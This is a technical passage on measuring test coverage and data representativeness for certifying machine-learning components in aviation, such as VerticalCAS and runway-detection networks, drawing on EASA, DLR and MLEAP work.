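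Some combinations cannot occur in a real domain, and a test generator has to avoid them. *ComOpT* (2021), a testing tool for automated driving, gives the example of a left turn on a straight road. Deleting a test with this combination after generation would also delete the possible pairs in it, such as a left turn in rain, so the generator has to place those pairs in other tests. In VerticalCAS, the DLR team's constraints leave 8,296 of the 11,120 pairs as possible.

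*Challenging Autonomy with Combinatorial Testing* (Diemert, Casey and Robertson, 2023) introduced CACTus, a framework that uses such combinations to describe the ODD's inputs and derive a manageable set of scenarios. According to Stefani and colleagues, the framework combines combinatorial testing with expert judgement to reduce the parameter space, but does not measure how well the resulting scenarios represent the operation. It is probably most useful in large domains, where experts must choose which values to combine before any algorithm can help.

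### Requiring several points in each cell

Setting a minimum number of points per cell avoids relying on a single test that may have passed by luck. The number of tests rises in proportion, so a minimum of 30 points in each of the 76,416 required cells would take about 2.3 million tests. The points also have to be independent. The simulated flight that recorded ten rows a second put ten points in every cell it passed through, so three near-identical flights would meet the minimum of 30 in those cells. Testers should therefore count separate encounters instead of rows.

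The subspace check in ForMuLA, a project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, is of this type. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the use case as a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground staff use its estimates to plan maintenance. The project mainly concerned formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system, but it also applied supporting statistical techniques, including goodness-of-fit tests, to the data.

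The two parameters in the subspace check, mission pattern and operating environment, are both categories, so nobody has to choose bin widths. Five mission patterns and four environments, for example, would give 20 subspaces, few enough for a person to spot an empty one on a plot. Nobody could inspect 76,416 cells that way. The wear on a bearing presumably also depends on continuous quantities such as load and temperature, and somebody would have to divide their ranges into bins. Stefani and colleagues present their ratio as a quantitative version of the same idea. It would be easy to add a minimum count to the ratio by treating a cell as covered only when it holds the required number of separate encounters.

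### Hulls, spheres and densities

Geometric measures avoid bins by treating the tests as points in space. One such measure uses the convex hull, the dent-free shape that encloses them all. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), which concerns experiments that drive a system through its range of states, defines coverage in two dimensions as

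C = A_dom / A_ROI

where A_dom is the area of the hull and A_ROI is the area of the region of interest. With three parameters, volumes replace the areas.

The hull detects missing extremes. If no test has an intruder more than 1,000 feet above, the hull does not extend past 1,000 feet. But tests inside the hull do not change the score, so eight tests at the corners of the VerticalCAS domain, such as one with an intruder 1,500 feet above, 60 seconds left and one's own aircraft climbing at full rate, would score 100% with nothing in between. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), a review of measures for engineering design, also notes that the hull is often sensitive to outliers, since one stray point can stretch it across a large empty region.

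The VerticalCAS domain is not convex once the constraints apply, so the assumption of convexity fails. Converging encounters form two separate regions, one with the intruder above and own aircraft climbing, and the other with the intruder below and own aircraft descending. A convex hull around both includes many diverging encounters that the team had excluded.

The hull is more useful for describing a boundary than for measuring coverage. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* uses a hull to approximate the ODD because tools for proving properties of neural networks can process that shape directly.

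*A Reinforcement Learning Approach* adds two measures because the hull does not show gaps. Both use a Voronoi diagram, which divides the space into cells, each containing the points closest to one sample. M is the area of the largest cell divided by the area of the hull, so a large M means a large gap. The coefficient of variation, CV, measures how unequal the cells are in area. For four samples at the corners of a square, C is 100% and CV is zero, which suggests complete and even coverage, but M is 25%, which indicates a large gap. The paper recommends reading the three measures together and says that no universal measure exists.

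A different geometric measure places a sphere around each sample and calculates how much of the domain the spheres fill. Hirschle and colleagues (2024) examined both this measure and the hull. Stefani and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. For example, if a square has sides of length 1 and a circle of radius 0.5 is centered on each corner, the circles do not overlap and their total area is 3.14, so the measure gives 314%. Most of that area lies outside the square, and 21% of the square is still uncovered. Counting only the area inside the square corrects this error, but the result still depends on the radius. In three dimensions, doubling the radius makes each sphere eight times as large, just as doubling the bin widths does for a cell.

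Using spheres also requires a common scale for feet, seconds and feet per minute. An engineer has to decide how many feet of altitude matter as much as one second, which is the same kind of decision as choosing bin widths. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* criticises a related measure, the smallest sphere that contains all the samples, for being sensitive to scaling.

Hirschle and colleagues proposed kernel density estimation as an alternative. It puts a smooth bump, the kernel, on each of the *n* samples and averages them:

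f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a sample and K is the bump, which is highest at the sample and falls with distance. Where f is low, few tests are nearby. Stefani and colleagues report that this approach showed promise for domains with many parameters and can locate thinly covered regions, which the hull cannot.

The bump's width, or bandwidth, determines which gaps are visible. Suppose the tests are spread evenly over relative altitude except for a 60-foot gap, or two empty bins. With a bell-shaped bump whose standard deviation is 10 feet, the estimated density in the middle of the gap falls almost to zero. With a standard deviation of 100 feet, it falls by only 24%, and an engineer could easily mistake the gap for ordinary variation.

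Because f is an average, it also falls in one place when testers add data elsewhere. A million extra tests at long times would lower the estimated density at short times, even though no short-time tests were removed. If an applicant sets a fixed threshold for f, more testing could therefore reduce the measured coverage. Summing the bumps instead of averaging them avoids this. Kernel density is a good way to find sparsely tested regions in a large domain, but a count of cells is easier for an authority to check.

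### Random and designed sampling

Testers who choose conditions at random need far more tests than there are cells, because they keep hitting cells that are already full. Suppose each test falls in one of the *N* required cells, all with the same probability. When *k* cells are still empty, the next test hits one of them with probability *k*/*N*, which takes *N*/*k* tests on average. Adding these up for every *k* from *N* down to 1 gives

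N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N × (ln N + 0.577)

Filling all 76,416 cells takes about 903,000 tests, or nearly 12 per cell. Half the cells are filled after about 53,000 tests and 99% after about 352,000. The remaining 1% takes another 551,000, including an average of 76,416 for the last cell. Doubling all the bin widths would reduce the total to about 93,000 tests.

Random testing wastes a smaller share of its tests when each cell needs many points, because most repeated hits then count toward the requirement. Putting at least 30 points in every required cell would take about 4.6 million random tests, twice the minimum.

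Latin-hypercube sampling, which the ForMuLA report suggests using to support its subspace check, spreads tests more evenly. To choose 100 tests, engineers divide each parameter's range into 100 equal intervals and combine them at random so that every interval appears exactly once. This guarantees at least one test in every altitude, time and rate bin of the unconstrained VerticalCAS grid.

A Latin hypercube does not guarantee any particular combination. Each test contains three pairs, so 100 tests contain at most 300 of the 11,120 possible pairs. An unlucky draw could put all the points on a diagonal, with the lowest altitude, shortest time and steepest descent together in one test and the highest values together in another. Engineers therefore usually generate several designs and choose one whose points are well spread. Adding tests improves coverage only gradually. A Latin hypercube of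 192,000 tests, as many as there are cells in the grid, would still leave about 37% of the cells empty, almost the same as random sampling.

Constraints can also break the guarantee. About 60% of the tests in an ordinary Latin hypercube would fall in cells that the DLR team excluded. If an engineer starts with 100 tests and deletes the ones in excluded cells, about 60 altitude bins lose their only test.

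Other test designs give different guarantees. A covering array is a list of tests that contains every combination of a chosen number of values, as the 6,000 pairwise tests do. Low-dispersion sequences limit the size of the largest untested gap, and NIST lists a driving-test tool, Paracosm, that combines them with combinatorial testing to define coverage. For a grid, the simplest design puts one test at a random position in each required cell. This guarantees a coverage ratio of 1, and a second campaign with new random positions tests different points.

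None of these designs can show what happens between the tests, but in a small domain the tests can be very close together. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, lists high-resolution coverage of the ODD as a realistic option for some low-complexity systems. It describes suitable networks as having a few well-defined numerical inputs with minimum and maximum values, which fits VerticalCAS. At 1,000 simulations a second, testing each of the 76,416 required cells once would take about 76 seconds.

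## Checking that the data follow the expected distribution

A test set with one encounter in each of the 76,416 required VerticalCAS cells would have a coverage ratio of 1, but it would not resemble real traffic. A combination that aircraft meet once in ten years would appear as often as one they meet every day. EASA also expects representative data, so an applicant has to state how often each condition should occur and then measure how far its data differ from those frequencies.

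### Choosing the target

A parameter's target distribution describes how often each of its values is expected to occur. Stefani and colleagues rank four sources for this distribution: real data, reference simulation, physical argument and expert judgement. All four have weaknesses.

Real data are the best starting point, but airliners already carry an earlier collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, whose advice affects how recorded close encounters end. VerticalCAS might give different advice, which would lead to different vertical rates. An applicant could take the start of each encounter from recorded traffic and simulate the rest with the new system. If the applicant uses a reference simulation to set the target distribution, that simulation has to be separate from the one that generated the test data, or the comparison is circular.

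The physical argument for a uniform distribution of time to closest approach is sound, but DLR's simulator recorded that time at a fixed rate as it counted down steadily, so the data were almost certain to match the distribution well.

For the demonstration, the team relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions instead of collecting operational data. It gave the aircraft's own vertical rate a normal distribution, which has a single bell-shaped peak, because extreme rates are rare. But extreme rates could also be rare in a distribution with three peaks, for level flight, climbs and descents.

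The team published two examples of how to document a target. Each gives the parameter, the shape of the distribution and the reason for choosing it, but neither gives figures such as a mean or standard deviation. A reviewer needs those figures to repeat the calculation, and an applicant who chose the standard deviation after seeing the data could turn a failure into a pass. For example, if the target for relative altitude is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 933 feet, 41% of encounters should be within 500 feet of the intruder's height, but with a standard deviation of 300 feet, 90% should be.

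The record should also state what the frequencies count. If they count recorded rows, a long encounter has more influence than a short one.

### Three measures of the difference

Suppose an applicant divides relative altitude into four bands: intruders more than 500 feet below, up to 500 feet below, up to 500 feet above, and more than 500 feet above. The target shares of the data are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

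The chi-squared test compares the number of encounters in each band with the number expected:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

Here *n* is the total number of encounters, pᵢ is the target share of band *i*, and Oᵢ is the number observed in it. If 1,000 encounters fall into the bands as 80, 420, 410 and 90, the four terms are 4, 1, 0.25 and 1, so χ² is 6.25. With four bands, χ² would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time if the encounters were independent samples from the target distribution. Since 6.25 is below 7.81, the test does not reject the target distribution at the usual 5% significance level.

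The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares shares instead of counts:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of bin *x* and Q(x) is its share of the data. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q gives a different result. In this order, the divergence is most sensitive to conditions that are in the target but missing from the data, so it suits a search for gaps.

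Cramér's V, in the form that Stefani and colleagues give for comparing data with a target, removes the sample size from χ²:

V = √(χ² / n)

V can be read as the typical relative error in a bin's share, weighted towards bins with larger target shares. A V of 0.08 means the shares are typically about 8% above or below their targets.

The table applies all three measures to the 1,000 encounters and to two other test sets.

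| Encounters in the four bands | Total | χ² | Chi-squared test | D_KL | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 420, 410, 90 | 1,000 | 6.25 | Not rejected | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 800, 4,200, 4,100, 900 | 10,000 | 62.5 | Rejected | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 5, 45, 45, 5 | 100 | 6.25 | Not rejected | 0.044 | 0.25 |

The first two sets have the same proportions, but the test rejects only the larger one. If the proportions stay fixed, χ² grows in proportion to *n*, while the limit of 7.81 depends only on the number of bands. Real data never match a target perfectly, so a large enough sample will nearly always fail. With 100 equally likely bins and 1.97 million rows, the size of DLR's data sets, a typical error of 0.8% in each bin is enough to fail the test.

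An applicant could turn the first set into the second by recording every encounter ten times. The test assumes independent samples, but rows from the same flight are not independent. Some rejections in a large simulation file may therefore come from treating each row as a separate encounter.

Conversely, a set may pass the test only because the applicant collected little data. In the third set, the outer bands contain only half the expected share of encounters, but 100 encounters are too few for the test to detect the shortfall.

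### ForMuLA's goodness-of-fit tests

EASA names the chi-squared test as a possible method, along with the Z-test, which usually compares averages, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It suggests these tests for parameters such as altitude and for simple features of the data, but does not set a threshold for passing.

According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA, the EASA and Collins Aerospace project on bearing wear, compared the durations of individual flight regimes with normal distributions stated in the ODD. The main example used the chi-squared test. The project also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, its Lilliefors variant (for when the mean and spread are estimated from the same data) and the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes.

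The ForMuLA report acknowledges that a test may reject data that appear to match the target on a plot. Changing the significance level can reverse the result, but the applicant then has to justify the new level. The project also had limited data, and the test is less reliable when a bin's expected count is small or zero. A common rule is that each bin should have an expected count of at least five.

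The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins, but it too rejects very small differences when the sample is large. At the 5% level, it rejects the expected distribution if the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 samples and 0.001 for 1.97 million.

### The DLR results

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues applied the three measures to VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations for each system. They compared each parameter separately with its target distribution, using 100 bins for most parameters and 20 for the intruder's speed, which has a narrow range.

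The chi-squared test rejected the expected distribution for every parameter, including time to closest approach in VerticalCAS, which is almost perfectly uniform. When the team repeated the test on time with different numbers of bins, the p-value stayed many orders of magnitude below 0.05. The team therefore relied on KL divergence and Cramér's V, and rated each on a five-step scale. A KL divergence below 0.05 is excellent, below 0.15 is good, and 0.5 or more is a failure. A V below 0.1 is excellent, below 0.2 is good, and 0.4 or more is a failure.

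| Parameter | Target | Bins reached | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VerticalCAS** | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| **HCAS** | | | | |
| Range to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent |
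| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |
| Intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444, excellent | 0.0202, excellent |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019, excellent | 0.0060, excellent |

Relative altitude is the team's main example of data that cover most of a range but in the wrong proportions. In most simulated encounters, the aircraft is within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spreads encounters across ±2,800 feet. The team concedes that the mismatch may come partly from the target distribution, because realistic encounters also concentrate at small vertical separations. It recommends replacing its assumed distributions with ones from operational surveillance data.

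Relative heading in HCAS failed on both measures. The uniform target is questionable here too, because aircraft tend to follow established routes and probably don't meet at every angle equally often.

The time parameter in VerticalCAS scored almost perfectly against its expected distribution, but the score covers only the data inside the ODD. The recorded times span 375% of the ODD's 40-second range. The team's plot shows a density of about 0.011 per second inside that range, which implies that only about 44% of the rows fall within it. An applicant should report this share next to the divergence, because an excellent rating could apply to only a small part of the file.

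The team accepts a parameter only if every bin contains at least one row and both measures are within a tolerance, such as "good" or better. Only four of the eight parameters have a row in every bin, and all four are also within the tolerance. Altitude has at least one empty bin, so the conflict between its two ratings would not affect the decision.

### Do the ratings hold up?

The conflict over altitude probably comes from a calculation error. Under the published formula, a V of 0.0013 for time in VerticalCAS would give χ² = nV² ≈ 3.3 for 1.97 million rows. With 100 bins, the chi-squared test rejects the expected distribution only when χ² exceeds about 123, so time would have passed easily. But Stefani and colleagues report that it failed by a wide margin.

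The explanation may be that V is normalised by the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size, as the paper's discussion describes. With 100 bins there are 99 degrees of freedom, and including that factor gives χ² ≈ 330, at which the test would indeed reject the expected distribution.

Multiplying the reported values by √99 should then recover the published formula. V for relative altitude becomes 1.67, a clear failure. Own vertical rate and bearing also fail, at 2.35 and 2.77, and range to intruder drops from excellent to moderate, at 0.21. The other three parameters that were excellent stay below 0.1. (Intruder speed has 20 bins, so its factor is √19.)

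A rough check supports the higher figure for altitude. If the target has a standard deviation of 933 feet and 90% of the data are within 500 feet of zero, V would be about 1.0 even with only two bins, one inside 500 feet and one outside. Both measures therefore seem to indicate that the altitude data do not match the target.

The team also set the thresholds itself. It describes them as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits, and bases those for V on conventions that Jacob Cohen proposed for behavioural research. The two scales do not match. When differences are small, D_KL is roughly V²/2, so a divergence of 0.05, the limit for excellent, corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is poor. The 100 encounters in the earlier example have an excellent divergence of 0.044 but only a moderate V of 0.25. Requiring both measures to be good therefore adds little to requiring a good V, unless some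 bins are empty or nearly empty.

The KL divergence is infinite if Q is zero in a bin that the target includes, so the team replaces the zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶. The choice of floor is arbitrary but affects the result. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁶), or about 0.09, to the divergence. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, it would add about 0.16. If the rest of the data matched the target perfectly, that change would lower the rating from good to moderate.

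Because of the floor, adding data can also worsen the result. One row out of 1.97 million is a share of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the floor, so putting a single row in the empty bin would raise its contribution from 0.09 to 0.10. The team's first condition rules out passing with empty bins but allows a bin with one row. The team acknowledges this weakness and suggests that future work set a minimum sample size for each bin.

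An applicant would need to set its own tolerances based on how a mismatch would affect safety. Too few encounters at small separations could leave dangerous advice undetected, while too few at 2,500 feet would usually matter much less.

### Matching one parameter at a time

Data can match every parameter's target distribution and still have the wrong combinations. Suppose that in real traffic the intruder is above in half of all encounters and below in the other half, and that one's own aircraft, independently, is climbing in half and descending in half. In a test set, one's own aircraft always descends when the intruder is above and always climbs when the intruder is below, with equal numbers of each. Both parameters match perfectly, with a divergence and a V of zero. But if the intruders are flying level, the aircraft are moving apart vertically in every encounter, so the set contains none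 of the converging encounters that are the main reason for having VerticalCAS.

Stefani and colleagues compare each parameter separately and do not study the joint distribution. For combinations, they rely on a separate completeness check, which records only whether each combination occurs. The test set above could pass that check with one converging encounter added to each missing cell, even if converging encounters were still far too rare.

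The same formulas work for combinations if each cell of the table counts as a bin. In the example, a table of four cells would reveal the problem. Larger tables need much more data. To expect at least five independent encounters in every cell, the applicant needs at least 30,000 encounters for the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time, and at least 960,000 for the full grid of 192,000 cells. These minimums rise if the target distribution is uneven. The applicant also has to supply a target share for every cell, perhaps from a vine copula fitted to operational data.

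### Filling rare cells or following real traffic

If a cell holds a share *p* of real encounters, the chance that *n* random encounters all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore requires *n* ≈ 3/p, or about three million encounters for a one-in-a-million cell. A tester would need about 9.9 million encounters for a 95% chance of hitting all of 1,000 such cells.

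Testers can instead build encounters for the empty cells, but this changes the distribution. The DLR simulations left 74,415 of the required VerticalCAS cells empty. Adding one row to each would hardly affect the proportions, since the new rows would make up 3.6% of the enlarged file, but adding thirty to each would raise that share to 53%.

Stefani and colleagues check the distribution before the combinations, because data added to correct the distribution also change the mix of combinations. However, adding data cannot make a covered combination uncovered, so an earlier coverage result would still hold unless the testers also deleted rows. Encounters added to cover missing combinations, however, can shift a distribution that previously matched. Covering the combinations first would therefore avoid some repeated work.

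The conflict reflects two established aims of testing. Stefani and colleagues pursue one with their strict coverage criterion, which counts every required cell equally. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists common reasons for testing without regard to frequency: software should be correct in every situation, precise usage figures are often unavailable, and highly reliable systems need testers to find rare faults. All of these apply to VerticalCAS. Relying on frequencies is also risky if they are wrong, because the best test plan for one set of usage frequencies may perform badly for another (*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing*, 2013).

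The alternative is to sample from an operational profile, a list of possible conditions with the frequency of each. Cotroneo and colleagues do this in their RELAI scheme, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes it as established practice for conventional software. The main advantage of this approach is that the results support a statement about reliability. If three million independent encounters drawn from real traffic produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million encounters. Passing one test in each of the 76,416 cells does not support such a figure, because the tests do not reflect how often each cell occurs.

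That statement holds only if the profile is accurate, as *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) notes. In an example from outside aviation, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The same model's expected score would be about 84% if four-fifths of the questions in use resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, but about 62% if those proportions were reversed.

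A collision-avoidance system needs both testing on a realistic sample of traffic and testing for strict coverage. Unnecessary advisories in ordinary traffic matter partly because they could happen often, so testers should estimate their rate from a realistic sample. Missed collisions involve rare combinations of conditions that such a sample might never contain, so strict coverage makes more sense wherever a near collision is possible.

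### Serving both aims

The simplest solution is to use two separate test subsets, one realistic and one of constructed encounters. The applicant would calculate the distribution measures on the realistic subset and the coverage ratio on both together. It should not quote a failure rate from the combined set, because the constructed encounters would distort that rate.

EASA wants applicants to pay attention to completeness and representativeness in the training, validation and test sets, but developers may have good reason to add extra rare encounters to the training set so that the network learns to handle them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses requiring representativeness only of the test set, a proposal that was very controversial within the working group that wrote the paper. It also accepts that representativeness is uncertain at best and may be impossible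 to achieve in some cases.

Another option is to use one test set and weight the results. If p_c is the share of real traffic in cell *c* and f_c is the share of tests that fail there, the estimated failure rate in service is

Σ p_c × f_c

Suppose a team runs 5,000 ordinary encounters and 5,000 tight ones, but tight encounters make up only 0.1% of real traffic. One ordinary test and 50 tight ones fail. The unweighted failure rate is 0.51%, while the rate weighted to match real traffic is 0.021%. The weighted rate is the better estimate of the failure rate in service, but it doesn't show that 1% of tight encounters fail, so the applicant should report that separately.

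*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) extends this idea by testing small variations around each original data point and weighting the results by the operational profile. Testing these variations gives more evidence about each location than a single pass-or-fail result, but it adds many tests without reducing the number of cells.

The accuracy of the weighted estimate depends on the shares, which are hardest to estimate for rare cells. The applicant can at least test how sensitive the estimate is to them by recalculating it with other plausible profiles, which needs no new tests. In the example, if tight encounters made up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.021% to about 0.030%.

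## Coverage when the input is a camera image

VerticalCAS takes in five numbers, and its ODD lists all five, so a cell describes the network's entire input to within the width of a bin. No list of parameters can do this for a network that takes in a photograph. EASA's concept paper includes the example of a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean that takes in a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so one image contains 786,432 numbers. Even if each number had only two bins, dark and light, the number of cells would be about 237,000 digits long.

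Nearly all of those cells would contain meaningless noise. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain that the images a camera could capture occupy only a small part of this space, which is difficult to characterise. Engineers can still count cells over conditions such as altitude and weather, but those conditions leave most of an image's content unspecified.

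### What the parameters leave out

Daedalean's landing aid is for light aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. Neural networks find the runway and its corners, and conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position. EASA lists the following main parameters. The right-hand column gives their effect on the image.

| Parameter | Domain | What it largely determines |
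|---|---|---|
| Altitude, distance, glide slope, lateral deviation | OD | Size, shape and position of the runway |
| Time of day | OD | Height of the sun, length of shadows |
| Weather | OD | Haze, cloud, wet surfaces |
| Brightness | ODD | Average pixel intensity |
| Contrast | ODD | Spread of pixel intensities |

The position parameters depend on one another. An aircraft on a 3-degree glide slope is about 318 feet above the runway when it is one nautical mile away, so most cells in a grid that treated altitude, distance and glide slope as independent would represent impossible combinations.

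Two images can match in every row of the table and still differ in:

- the background, such as farmland, water or a straight road beside the runway;
- the runway surface, with worn markings, tyre rubber or patches of new asphalt;
- the position of glare, shadows and reflections;
- objects that hide part of the runway, such as trees in front of a corner;
- dirt or raindrops on the lens.

An applicant can add some of these to the list. Adding ten kinds of background, four surface conditions and five positions of glare would multiply the number of cells by 200. But EASA considers it impossible to codify every background, and it warns that checking only listed parameters may be too shallow for images. Stefani and colleagues checked one parameter at a time, which at least covers the inputs that VerticalCAS receives. For a runway image, the same method would check only the parameters in the table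 above.

Another option is to make the runway itself a parameter. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes training a runway detector on every runway where the aircraft is expected to operate, which it calls "healthy" overfitting. The applicant can then count runways like any other category, and the range of backgrounds becomes much smaller. New buildings, snow and roadworks can still change a familiar background. The approach also restricts the ODD to the listed runways. Daedalean's data split allows a wider claim because it ensures that the test set includes some runways the network has not trained on.

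### Measuring the image itself

Cima and colleagues recommend adding parameters that describe the image, which they call image quality metrics. Brightness is the average pixel intensity and contrast is the standard deviation. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, and a high value suggests a richly textured scene. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has grey level *i*, the usual formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

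These metrics detect conditions that the flight parameters miss. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight test in which the camera had a fixed aperture and a 5-millisecond limit on exposure. The camera's images were therefore darker than the scene appeared to the human eye, which the time of day alone would not have shown.

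However, the metrics do not depend on where things are in the image. Suppose half of a grey image has intensity 50 and the other half, washed out by glare, has intensity 200. Brightness is 125, contrast is 75 and entropy is 1 bit, whether the glare covers the runway or the field next to it. Calculating the metrics separately for each part of the image, as Cima and colleagues suggest for some uses, would distinguish the two cases.

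Developers often adjust every image to a standard brightness before passing it to the network, but the original brightness still matters for coverage. A very dark photograph may contain less detail than a well-lit one, and brightening it does not restore the detail. Cima and colleagues point out that the adjustment only moves the difference to another parameter, possibly one that nobody is tracking. The coverage record should therefore use the original brightness.

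*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) also defines the ODD at two levels, first for the landing system and then for the images, using LARD, a data set for detecting runways during landing approaches. An image-level ODD makes more of the input measurable, but somebody still has to list what it includes.

### Which omissions matter to the network

Altering part of an image and measuring how the output changes can show whether a model relies on that part. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred either the runway or its background in images from approaches at Brno, Buochs and a site in Florida, then compared the errors in the estimated glide slope, lateral deviation, distance and altitude. In nearly all cases, blurring the runway increased the error significantly more than blurring the background did.

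This is reassuring, since the network should rely on the runway, but there were exceptions. The team marked several intervals for further study, including the glide-slope estimate between 90 and 75 seconds before the runway at Buochs. On the same approach, the runway's corners mattered less and the area around them mattered more as the aircraft came closer. Three approaches are too few to justify leaving background out of a coverage analysis, but they suggest that an applicant with limited time should look first at variation on the runway.

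Networks can also rely on features that no engineer would think to list. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors rest on a part with a similar triangular shape. The developers could have filled every cell for distance, light and weather without discovering this.

### The methods that MLEAP studied

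EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. The French testing laboratory LNE and the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis carried out the project from May 2022 to May 2024. EASA's concept paper lists four of the methods the project had identified for assessing completeness or representativeness.

**Principal component analysis** (PCA) plots each image as a point. It treats the image as a long list of numbers and finds the direction in which the data set varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. These two directions are the plot's axes. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly, and treats a cluster or an empty area as a possible sign that the data set is incomplete.

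An even spread of points in the plot is a reasonable aim for completeness but not for representativeness, since real landings cluster around common conditions. The plot also gives most weight to whatever changes the most pixels. A distant runway of 60 by 20 pixels fills less than 0.5% of a 512 by 512 image, so a change in the sky can dominate both axes while a missing runway marking barely moves a point. PCA is also linear, which Cima and colleagues mention as a weakness. The PCA midpoint between an image with the runway on the left and one with it on the right shows two faint runways instead of one in the middle.

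**Graph-based analysis** sorts samples into a tree, with a branch for each combination of features. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 landing images show haze, ten of those are from the early morning, and all ten are from more than two miles away. The tree shows that the set has no close view of a runway in early-morning haze. EASA suggests finding the thresholds that enclose 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, to show how unbalanced the set is. The method suits data with few engineered features. For photographs, it can use only their labels, so it misses the same gaps as a grid of cells.

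**Entropy-based analysis** works with any type of data. It identifies regions of the data set that probably have too few samples for their complexity. A hundred images may be plenty for runways surrounded by plain snow but too few for runways in cities. EASA stresses that the result depends on which elements the entropy describes. For example, entropy calculated from grey levels alone stays the same when an image's pixels are shuffled, even though the runway is no longer recognizable.

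**Sample-wise similarity analysis** compares one data set with another, such as the test set with the training set. A simple version would find the most similar training image for each test image and examine the pairs that match worst. This method can't detect conditions missing from both sets, such as a wet runway. A very close match may mean that the sets contain neighbouring frames from the same landing and so are not independent. Daedalean takes both runways and landings into account when it splits its data.

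### What the project found

MLEAP tried methods first on small practice sets, then on larger ones with tasks similar to its aviation applications, and finally on the applications themselves. The practice data include 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 111,190 images of plants, 1,000 training images for detecting craters, and 8,338 voice recordings from 400 speakers, according to EASA's slides for a July 2024 conference (EASA, 2024).

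None of the three aviation applications involved runways. The table shows the data for each application and the outcome of the work on completeness and representativeness. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises that outcome by type of data.

| Application | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | Tables of numbers, with the ODD split to match 45 model elements | Results that needed expert analysis |
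| Visual inspection of aircraft | Photographs of dents and lightning strikes, indoors and outdoors | Results that needed expert analysis |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 150 hours of Airbus recordings and about 34 hours from open sources | No helpful results from speech embeddings |

An embedding is a short list of numbers that a network produces to represent a longer input, in this case a recording. Galibert and colleagues describe the results overall as encouraging and say they dismissed few methods. They also found that no method was enough on its own for any problem, and that most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness.

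The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect these two properties, some from the ODD and others from the development process or other data requirements. No tool it tested could isolate even some of them. If a plot of runway images has a gap, someone therefore has to look at the images around it to tell whether the cause is a missing weather condition, a missing type of runway or a fault in how the team prepared the images.

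When EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024, two months before the project ended, it expected the final report to provide criteria for how and when to use the methods. But Galibert and colleagues say that the report's selection grid is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant can use the grid to justify trying a method on images, but the grid does not set a passing score.

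They generally advise using the ODD to specify the data before collection, then using the trained model's behaviour to correct the ODD. For a landing aid, the ODD might require images in haze, and poor results on wet runways might then lead the team to add surface condition as a parameter. This is sensible if the team takes those results from the validation data, not the test set.

### The distribution discriminator

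EASA and Daedalean published a joint report in 2020, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, which proposed a more general test. A distribution discriminator is a function D that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. It must meet two conditions:

1. D is high for data sets that come from the intended distribution.
2. D is low for data sets that do not.

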